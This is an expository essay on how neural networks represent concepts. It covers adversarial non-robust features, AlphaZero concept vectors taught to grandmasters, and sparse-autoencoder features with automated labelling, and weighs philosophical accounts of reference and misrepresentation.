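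They count as a feature any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are only two classes, with y = 1 for deer and y = −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

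Two features could both equal 1 for every deer and −1 for every cat, where one measures the shape of the ears and the other measures some fine texture. Suppose the permitted changes can shift the ear feature by at most 0.2 and the texture feature by 2. In the worst case, y · f falls from 1 to 0.8 for the ears and from 1 to −1 for the texture, so the texture is useful but not robust. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor the ear feature over the texture feature.

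To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training picture, they picked a target class and altered the picture in 100 small steps, each of which made the network more confident of the target. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes could not exceed 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, the largest allowed change is about 0.009 per value. They then replaced the label with the target, so that a picture anyone would call a cat was now labelled "deer". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

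They chose the targets in two ways. In one version the target was random, so what people see in a picture had nothing to do with its label. In the other, each class moved to the next one in the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every deer became a "dog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine groups of animals. The accuracies on ordinary test photographs were:

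| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because the dataset's classes are the same size, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. In Restricted ImageNet, by contrast, dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories.

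The 43.7% is the most surprising figure because, in that version, every training picture labelled "deer" showed a cat, and every picture of a deer was labelled "dog". A network that relied on what people see would have called an ordinary deer a dog and been wrong about nearly every test picture. Only the alterations connected the training pictures with the right classes. The test photographs were unaltered, so whatever the new network learned from the alterations must also occur in ordinary pictures of deer.

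An alteration could also have added a faint trace of something visible, such as antlers. Ilyas and colleagues report that another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. They are a poor explanation of the accuracy in the other version, where a faint antler would have been a weaker signal than the whole cat in the same image.

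Different networks also seem to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the patterns being in the photographs rather than a product of how one network processes them.

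### Shortcuts, artefacts and blind spots

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues argued that a real feature should help a network however it learns. They used a related set of pictures that Ilyas's team had also designed. To make each picture, a researcher alters a photograph until a network's last internal layer responds to it as it does to a second photograph, then gives it the second photograph's label. The altered picture still looks like the original. In Ilyas's experiment, a new network trained on these pictures and their labels classified 87.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

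Li and colleagues trained networks on pictures of this kind by three methods that don't use labels: matching two distorted versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the three methods was 0.307 for these pictures and 0.791 for pictures containing the robust features, which were made in the same way but with a network that resists adversarial examples. The researchers concluded that the invisible patterns are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only for the kind of training that produced them.

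The ratios can be low for another reason. Suppose a picture shows a cat but is labeled "deer" because of a faint alteration. A network trained without labels is likely to represent the cat and unlikely to keep the alteration, and even a perfect representation of the cat won't help the classifier answer "deer". A property can also be real without helping every learner, just as a bird's song helps a listener identify the bird but is no use to a photographer. The study still weakens the idea that any good learner would find these patterns. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

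The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised a different doubt in 2020, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*. A pattern that predicts well may belong to the things in the pictures, or it may be an artefact, a by-product of how a system processes its data. Bright spots caused by reflections inside a lens are one example. Someone who knows nothing about lenses could correctly learn that the spots mean the sun is near the frame, but still mistake them for objects in the sky. Buckner argues that we have to understand how such patterns arise before we can decide whether to study them or get rid of them.

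The relabelling experiment rules out an artefact that exists only in one network, since the new network used what it had learned on unaltered photographs. It can't rule out artefacts of the photographs themselves. Photographs of deer and cats might differ in the cameras used or in how software shrank them. A network could then classify both the training and the test pictures correctly using a pattern that has nothing to do with deer. Testing it on new photographs, taken and processed differently, would help show whether it relies on such a pattern.

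Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns at all. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the relabelling result and then separated these examples from those that do. They trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random start. If an altered picture also changed the copies' answers, they took it to exploit patterns in the data. If it changed only the original's answer, they called it an adversarial bug, a flaw in one particular set of weights.

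When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured the pictures, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples still produced the false answer, but 85.7% of those they had designed to fool a single network went back to the original answer. Networks trained on the single-network examples also learned nothing useful for ordinary photographs. Very small alterations often relied on blind spots, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data. However, the copies all learned in the same way, so they could share a processing quirk, and their agreement alone isn't enough to answer Buckner.

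*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives another account of what an alteration contains. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose fifty features each overlap with the "deer" direction by 0.1. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.2, each adds only 0.02 to "deer", but together they add 1. On this account, the alteration consists of "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", and a new network can learn from it because the individual features are useful. Some of these features might have ordinary names, such as grass or fur, even though there is no name for the combination.

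In one classifier that Gorton and Lewis examined with sparse autoencoders, strong attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as their account predicts. But they couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they don't know how much of the network's vulnerability superposition explains. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a 2025 study of the same mechanism, concludes that superposition can make a network vulnerable by itself but isn't necessary for vulnerability, and presents it as an addition to earlier explanations.

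Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts in a very small network with 100 input features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. But Elimadi had made the strong features thirty times as large as the weak ones, so we can't infer much from the result about what photographs contain. He still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

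### What the invisible patterns stand for

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The invisible patterns meet the first two conditions, because they predict the class of ordinary photographs and altering them changes the network's answer.

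Whether the activations meet the third condition depends on which property they stand for. If they stand for deer, they misrepresent the altered picture of a cat. If they stand for a certain fine pattern in the picture, they are correct, because the attacker did put that pattern there. The mistake then comes later, when the network goes from the pattern to "deer". The pattern and the deer occur together in the training pictures, so those pictures don't favour either reading. Activations that stand for the pattern could still misrepresent it, for example if a researcher copied them from a picture that had the pattern to one that didn't.

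The patterns therefore seem to have a referent that people have no name for. The activations stand for something in ordinary photographs, and a second network can detect it there. It is safest to call this a statistical property of pictures, because the experiments don't show whether it comes from the animals, the cameras or a mixture of many familiar things. An adversarial bug, by contrast, changes one network's answer but corresponds to no property of ordinary photographs, so it has no referent.

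People can refer to a property they can't perceive. Nobody can see radioactivity, but a physicist can measure it with a Geiger counter and notice when the counter is faulty. A researcher could similarly use a network to detect one of the invisible patterns and compare the network's results with those of networks trained in other ways, much as looking and reaching served as checks on each other in Drescher's program.

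### Chess concepts taught by example

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so it may well use ideas that no human has. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 paper by Lisa Schut and colleagues, reports an attempt to find such ideas and teach them to people.

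They began with difficult positions, where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play the search preferred with a weaker line it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred lines consistently scored higher than the weaker ones, using as few of the activations' numbers as possible. They called this direction a concept vector. They had not specified which chess ideas to look for, so at this stage a vector might have reflected only chance.

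The first filter tested whether a vector was teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose the wrong move in positions with a high score for the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version's choices on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the vector if this training improved its choices more than training on unrelated positions did.

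The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which AlphaZero's activations vary, once for human games and once for its own. They then reconstructed each concept vector from each set of directions, and kept the vector if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was more accurate. A vector that passes fits AlphaZero's play better than human play, but the idea may not be new to humans, since players may know an idea and seldom use it.

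Four of the world's leading grandmasters then took part in a study with three stages. They first solved a set of puzzles, which were positions with a high score for one of the concepts. Next they saw the same positions again together with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations. Finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The shares of correct answers were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
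|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The grandmasters had only examples of what to do, with no name or definition. This is close to how procedural semantics describes meaning, since what the players learned from the program was a way to choose moves.

All four players improved, but each attempted only about a dozen puzzles per stage, so one extra correct answer raised a score by six to eight percentage points. The fourth player's gain may have been no more than that. No comparison group practised on other positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the players may also have learned something general about its style. For example, it often prefers a quiet move where a human would attack. The researchers could have checked this by teaching a player one concept and testing him on both that concept and another. If he improved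 equally on both, he had not learned the particular concept.

The earlier version of AlphaZero is better evidence on this point than the grandmasters, because the researchers also trained it on unrelated positions for comparison. A vector that reflected only chance should not have helped it with new positions, so something these positions have in common must explain why the vector helped.

It is also fairly clear what a concept vector could stand for in chess, because the rules determine whether a plan works in a given position, however AlphaZero or anyone else evaluates it. A vector could stand for a property such as "a slow regrouping of the pieces is worth more here than an immediate attack", and it would misrepresent a position in which the attack wins. The better reading is again that the vectors have referents people haven't named. The case is stronger than for the image patterns in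 one respect, since people could learn to act on at least some of the concepts, but the study doesn't show that each vector stands for a single property. One vector might combine several ideas that a chess teacher would explain separately, which makes the case weaker than for the image patterns in that respect.

### New words for a machine's concepts

Once people can use a concept, they can also name it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who was also one of Schut's co-authors, recommend inventing new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach a machine. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be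 informative.

Their experiments add one new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, called its embedding. For a word about length, the training examples pair requests that contain the word with answers of the desired length. After training, a user could control the length of answers by including the word in a request. A second word made the model's answers to the same request more varied.

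The method is attractive for interpretation because the rest of the model stays the same, so the new word can only trigger abilities that the model already has. But these experiments only show that a model can learn a new word for a concept people already have, such as length or variety. They don't test the harder half of the proposal, in which people learn a word for a concept that only the machine has.

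A new word's referent can also be undetermined. If all the long answers in the training examples were also formal, the word could refer to either length or formality. In a later paper by Hewitt and others, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, models described their new words in ordinary English. Some of the synonyms they gave had much the same effect on the model as the new word, though to people the two seemed unrelated. Like "fog", such a synonym would mislead anyone who read it in its usual sense.

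### Concepts that may resist translation

Hewitt's proposal assumes that people can learn a machine's concepts once they have words for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider that people may be unable to learn some of them. They distinguish the concepts that people share with a machine from those they don't. Some of the unshared concepts become understandable with effort, good explanations or translation. The rest, which they call alien concepts, affect what the machine does, but nobody can effectively translate them into human terms.

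The lack of a name is therefore weak evidence that a concept is alien. AlphaZero's concepts had no names, yet grandmasters seem to have learned something from a few examples. The study doesn't show that alien concepts are rare, however, because Schut and colleagues discarded every vector that they couldn't teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero before testing whether people could learn the rest. If the program had concepts that are very hard to teach, this filter may well have removed them.

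Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability research depends on alien concepts being few or unimportant. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a sufficiently similar intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, and they leave others to define "sufficiently similar".

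They suggest an analogy with computers, any of which can imitate any other if it has enough memory and time, but this isn't enough to support the conjecture. A person with a pencil could in principle work through all of AlphaZero's calculations for one move and find out which move it chose, but she might still have no idea why it was good or what to do in a similar position. The grandmasters came closer to understanding this without doing any of the calculations.

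The invisible patterns in photographs are better candidates for alien concepts than anything in the chess study. A new network learns to recognise deer from the altered pictures, although people who look at thousands of them see only cats mislabelled as deer. But researchers can measure the patterns, build datasets from them and predict when they will mislead a network, so the patterns are not wholly beyond human understanding. If the mixture account is right, a very long list of the ingredients might be a complete translation.

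Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A heat map that highlights a deer's antlers may make sense to a person but leave out much of what the network used. They suggest building human preferences into the training instead. A network they trained on adversarial examples classified 90.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained the ordinary way. On pictures altered to cause mistakes, the first network scored 70.9% and the second 0%. For a classifier, it may be reasonable to give up a few points of accuracy for features that people can see. The same approach would make little sense for anyone who wants to learn from AlphaZero, because its unfamiliar concepts are what they could learn.

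## Automatic descriptions of features in language models

Schut and her colleagues needed leading grandmasters to test a small set of AlphaZero's concepts. Researchers who study language models may have hundreds of thousands of features to describe, too many for any group of experts to examine. So they have one language model describe another's features with short labels, such as "legal language" or "birdwatching". Each label is a proposal about what a feature stands for.

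### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons are hard to label because many of them are active in unrelated contexts. A common explanation is superposition, the overlap between the directions of different features. A sparse autoencoder is a simple second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites each activation as a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity, gives the usual equations, which amount to:

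z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation, z is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. E and D are tables of numbers, b and c are adjustments that stay the same for every activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets E, D, b and c to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. A further rule keeps most of z at zero. Some autoencoders are trained with a penalty on large totals in z, while the newer TopK type keeps only the k largest strengths.

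Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let b and c be zero, and let E and D use the same directions. If the activation is (−1, 1.74), its dot products with the three directions are −1, about 2 and about −1. Only the second feature remains active, with a strength of 2, and 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) gives back (−1, 1.74).

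Real autoencoders are much larger. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) studies one with about 131,000 features for a single layer of Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model. A sparse autoencoder of any size learns only to rebuild activations from a few features. It doesn't predict text, and its training doesn't require a feature to stand for anything.

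### Writing and scoring labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automatic method of labelling in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to single neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. A language model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations.

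In the following invented example, two labels compete to describe one neuron:

| | Her | lawyer | met | the | baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "legal professions" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "professions" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Activations predicted from the label "legal professions" have a correlation of 1 with the real activations, compared with 0.61 for "professions". If the passage had not mentioned the baker, both labels would have scored 1. Scores can therefore distinguish two labels only if the sample includes text for which their predicted activations differ.

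OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, but just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Most of the neurons with these high-scoring explanations weren't very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did.

Even a high score showed mainly that a label fit the texts on which a neuron was most active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied a stricter test, which required a neuron to be active for all texts that refer to the concept in its label and for no others. By this test, even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates. The study also intervened on the neurons and found little or no causal effect related to the concepts in their labels.

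Researchers have since applied the method to autoencoder features, usually with scoring that takes less compute. In detection, a language model reads a feature's label and picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones on which the feature is active. Both tests still measure only how well the label fits the inputs.

### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

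OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work gives a simple example of what such labels leave out. A neuron that is active at every full stop might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate in both cases, so an interpreter could not tell from it what the neuron was for.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels based on a feature's inputs with labels based on its effects. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's output vector by the model's final activations. In their first method for finding a feature's effects, the researchers multiplied each output vector by the feature's direction instead. If the direction were (2, −1) and the vectors for "war" and "bank" were (3, 1)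 and (0.5, 2), then, leaving out a rescaling step, "war" would score 5 and "bank" −1, so the feature would promote "war" and suppress "bank". In the second method, they held the feature at a high value while the model read 32 random passages, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. In both methods, another language model turned the list of tokens into a label.

In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main example, the two kinds of label differ. The feature is active mostly in sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. They combine the two descriptions and conclude that the feature promotes the concept of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". It would help the model continue "The airlines cut their fares again, starting a price" with "war".

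Someone who knew only the input label might amplify the feature to make a model discuss business competition, and get text about war instead. With only the output label, they might find the feature active in a report about supermarkets and suspect that the model is about to mention soldiers. The input label is the practical counterpart of a declarative account, and the output label is the counterpart of a procedural one. Smith called the two accounts parts of one story, and the labels also work best together.

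The labels match Smith's terms only approximately. His procedural consequence includes every change that a structure causes inside the machine, while an output label covers only a feature's effect on the model's words. An input label lists what activates a feature, which may not be what the feature stands for. In the example, the two labels fit a feature that stands for a kind of rivalry that people describe as war, but they also fit one that stands for the fact that "war" is likely to come next.

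Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare the methods on thousands of features. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a language model read the label and three sets of texts, each set written while the researchers amplified a different feature. The label passed if the model picked the set written while the labeled feature was amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

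Input-based labels usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For neurons in one version of Llama 3.1, they passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for labels based on output vectors. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for output-based labels. Labels that combined the methods generally did best on both tests. These results are modest, since even a label that is much too broad could pass the input test. The feature only has to be slightly more active in one set of five sentences than in the other.

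The researchers also compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma-2 features whose labels had passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23% the two labels described different aspects of the feature. One such feature was active at references to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. In these pairs, the input label can correctly describe the feature's causes and the output label its effects, but an interpreter has little reason to prefer either as the referent.

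Effects also helped to activate "dead" features, which are never active on the texts that researchers have collected. These made up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from the tokens that dead features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of those from the residual stream but only 9% of those from another part of the network. So a feature may seem dead only because nobody has found the right text. But in 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker for the start of a text. This is an unusual input, so activation there is weak evidence that a feature stands for anything in ordinary text.

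A feature with a weak effect on the output may still be useful. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the network can partly make up for it, to a degree that varies between inputs. An output label therefore describes the feature's effect together with the rest of the network's response.

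### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a good label showed that a feature had acquired a referent in training, features from an untrained network should be hard to label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the finished models and on several random versions. One version had the parameter values from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained values with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

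They also ran a control in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the same token got different numbers each time it appeared. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a version of Llama 3.1 label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

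The examples suggest why random networks do so well. In the largest model, before training, one feature was active at the word "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, student papers and a driver's papers. Except in the control, a word enters the network as the same numbers every time. Random layers distort these numbers, but enough of the pattern seems to remain for an autoencoder to detect the word. Heap and colleagues consider whether random layers preserve sparse structure already in the input or increase it, and leave open which effect matters more.

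A label can make such a feature seem more meaningful than it is. Another feature from the untrained network was active at the word "trainers". Its label began with "nouns denoting people who train others", but its top passages included one about simulators that people practise on and one about sports shoes. The feature tracked a spelling, so the concept in the label came from the labelling model.

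Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random networks were better separated by a different measure, entropy, which they used to calculate how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and two bits if it is spread evenly over four. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, while the random networks' features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Some trained features were active at many different tokens and still had labels that scored well, whereas the random networks' labels tended to get worse as the activity spread out.

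Heap and colleagues conclude that the average label score can be high even for features that training did not produce. They say explicitly that this doesn't mean autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and they cite earlier work on chess transformers in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

The label "papers" can mean that a feature is active at that word or that it represents the word. The random network's "papers" feature is active at the word, but the network's predictions are useless and no training selected the feature for any purpose. Under Harding's conditions, the feature doesn't represent the word, because the network doesn't use the information it carries. A feature that looks the same in a trained network may represent the word, because later layers depend on it. Both features would get the same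 label, so an interpreter needs an intervention or a comparison with a random copy of the network to tell which kind she has found.

### Different features from the same activations

Autoencoders also differ in which features they find in a model. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. The two differed only in the random seed that set their starting values.

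The features in an autoencoder have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair the features of the two autoencoders so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the angle between directions, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Each feature has one direction for encoding and one for decoding. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both directions were paired with the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

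By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. The autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on the small model, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one autoencoder.

Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. One feature with a good label was active at abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for detection. Its partner in the other autoencoder was active at short groups of characters inside longer words, and its label scored 0.56. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned of the first feature.

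Both features could still be real, because each autoencoder might find a different subset of the model's features. Consistent with this, the features that all nine autoencoders shared tended to be the ones that were active most often, which are the easiest to find. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders agreed less. If autoencoders were sampling from one fixed set of features, larger ones should agree more, because each would cover more of the set.

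Autoencoders can also divide the same activations in different ways. Suppose a model represents "cat", "cats", "dog" and "dogs" by adding a direction for the animal to a direction for singular or plural. Two autoencoders could then find these features:

| Word | Active in the first autoencoder | Active in the second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| cat | Feline, singular | The word "cat" |
| cats | Feline, plural | The word "cats" |
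| dog | Canine, singular | The word "dog" |
| dogs | Canine, plural | The word "dogs" |

Both autoencoders rebuild every activation perfectly, and all eight features could have perfect labels. Only the first has features that match the parts that make up the model's activations. But the second needs one active feature per word instead of two, so a rule that rewards sparsity would favour it.

Studies of real autoencoders have found similar divisions. *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, by Leask and others, used a second autoencoder to split the features of a first one into more specific features. Paulo and Belrose, who discuss this paper, add that a larger autoencoder may have several narrower features in place of one feature in a smaller autoencoder. A general feature can also stay inactive on inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, if an autoencoder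 has a feature for words that begin with L and another for "lion", the general feature may not activate on "lion".

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features a model uses. However, agreement between seeds depends on the method. It was higher for autoencoders with a penalty on total strength than for the TopK type, and it increased with longer training. Earlier studies of such autoencoders on GPT-2, with fewer features, had found that over 90% of features were shared between seeds.

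Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which individual features varied between autoencoders, but the subspaces they occupied (the sets of directions they jointly covered) were reproducible. This resembles the predictive states of hidden Markov models, where single coordinates were arbitrary but the state as a whole was not. In the cats and dogs example, both autoencoders cover the same directions, so an interpreter could safely say that the model distinguishes four words, but she would need further evidence before saying that it has a feature for plurals.

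The choice matters in practice to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that if two runs extract different concepts, the same change to a concept will alter the model's activations in different ways. They want methods guaranteed to give a unique result, which requires stating in advance what kinds of concepts the method may find.

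### A horse feature and a cow at night

When a feature is active on text that its label doesn't cover, the label may be right and the feature wrong, though so far we have counted such cases against the label. Suppose a feature is active whenever a text describes a horse, and also when a text describes a cow in a dark field. If a feature stands for whatever its activity correlates with, this one stands for "a horse or a cow at night", and it is correct to be active on the cow text. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a theory based on correlation adds every mistake to the content with another "or".

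Automatic scoring has the same bias. If 95 of 100 sampled texts that activate the feature are about horses and 5 are about cows at night, the label "horses" covers only 95 of them, while "horses or cows at night" covers all 100 and scores higher. A procedure that chooses labels by score can therefore never classify an activation as a mistake if the exception can be described in the label.

The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies this problem to interpreting trained networks. One participant, John, notes that a true horse feature might seem to represent several unrelated things because the network is sometimes wrong. The other, Steve, presents the teleosemantic response that training may have kept the feature because it was active for horses. Its activity for a cow would then be a malfunction, like that of a heart that stops pumping blood. For a language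 model, the evidence would be whether the feature's activity for cows in the dark increased the model's error during training.

Autoencoder features add a complication because the language model's training selected its weights for predicting text, while a separate training process selected the features for reconstructing the model's activations. A feature that exists only because it helps the autoencoder has no function in the model. An interpreter therefore has to show that the model relies on a feature before asking what the model's training selected it for.

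The autoencoder can also introduce the mistake. A reader of the dialogue suggests that a network's own cat detector might ignore raccoons while the autoencoder's version responds to them. The autoencoder's feature for words that begin with L probably has the opposite error. It stays inactive at "lion" because the autoencoder has assigned that word to another feature, though the model still represents the word's first letter.

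Another reader objects that training may never have included a cow at night, in which case it can't have selected for or against the response. The same problem arose for a classifier whose training pictures contained no wolves. The reader suggests that the response was a malfunction all along if it would disappear as soon as further experience showed it to be harmful. Researchers could test this in a language model by continuing its training on texts about animals in the dark and checking whether the feature stopped responding to cows. But the result would depend on which texts they chose, since stories in which nobody finds out what the animal was would provide nothing to correct the response.

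A third reader offers a rival view that doesn't depend on history, in which activity at the cow is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. If someone sees the shape in the field and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, but it reveals a cow, the prediction was wrong. If they expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the state simply meant "horse or cow at night". John says that a similar view, which ties what a belief is about to expected observations, is much closer to his own, and that he and Steve sometimes argue about it.

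For a language model, output-based labels provide this kind of evidence. Suppose the feature is active on text about a cow in the dark and raises the probability of "saddle", "rider" and "neighed". The model then predicts the text as if the animal were a horse, and predicts poorly when the next line mentions milking. If the feature instead raises the probability of "neighed" and "mooed" equally, it more plausibly stands for either animal, but an input-based label would be the same in both cases.

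The predictive view has a weakness when the model's task is to predict text. Suppose the narrator of a story mistakes a cow for a horse and keeps calling it one. A feature that makes the model more likely to predict "horse" then leads to good predictions, although the animal is a cow. On the predictive view, the feature made no mistake, so it seems to track what the narrator will call the animal. Steve makes a related point about a model that writes that the earth is flat. The model may be predicting the next token well, and the claim is an error only by its readers' standard.

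Teleosemantics doesn't avoid this problem, since the same predictions determined what training kept. It will therefore often agree with the predictive view about a language model. The two differ for a network with the right structure but no training history, which can make bad predictions but has no functions. They also differ when a later part of the network corrects the feature. If another component detects the word "udder" and suppresses "neighed", the model's prediction is fine, so there is no error on the predictive view, but the feature's activity could still count as wrong given what training selected it for.

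Landau and Keren argue that a state's function depends on the parts of the system that use it as well as on what caused it. An interpreter could therefore test the corrected feature by blocking the component that detects "udder" and checking whether the horse feature then leads to predictions about riders and saddles. If it does, the network uses the feature as a sign of horses, which is a good reason to keep the label "horses" and count the cow as an error.

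### Features that are hard to put into words

All of these methods produce a phrase in English, so they work only for features that a phrase can describe. OpenAI listed this among the limits of its 2023 method. A neuron's behaviour may be too complicated for a short explanation, or the neuron may represent a single concept that people have no word for.

Methods based on effects are limited by the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to have trouble with features that words don't naturally express, such as those that track position in the text. For example, a feature might become steadily more active towards the end of each line. The passages that activate it most would have no subject in common, and amplifying it might make a line break more likely but hardly any words. Using a labelling model to look for a shared topic would therefore fail, even though the feature has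 a definite referent, which is position in the line.

A feature that Heap and colleagues found in the trained version of the largest Pythia model illustrates such failures. The passages that activated it most strongly were about a version of the Java programming tools, a geometry text with unreadable symbols, and a line of computer code. The automatic label described punctuation and grammatical elements such as hyphens, commas and prepositions, "often indicating connections, contrasts, or clarifications". A person might have guessed "technical notation". The feature might also represent several unrelated things, something that has no name, or nothing.

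We can't tell from a poor label score which of these possibilities applies, and most of the labels in the 2023 study scored poorly. Some of the failures came from the labelling model. OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its explanations, and that more capable models wrote better explanations. If a feature's label improves in these ways, the feature already had a pattern that could be described.

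Whether a model can describe its own features is a separate question. GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons from a record of their activity, so a good label doesn't show that GPT-2 could have produced it. A feature might affect a model's answers even if no question could get the model to mention it, and anyone relying on the model's description of itself would miss that feature.

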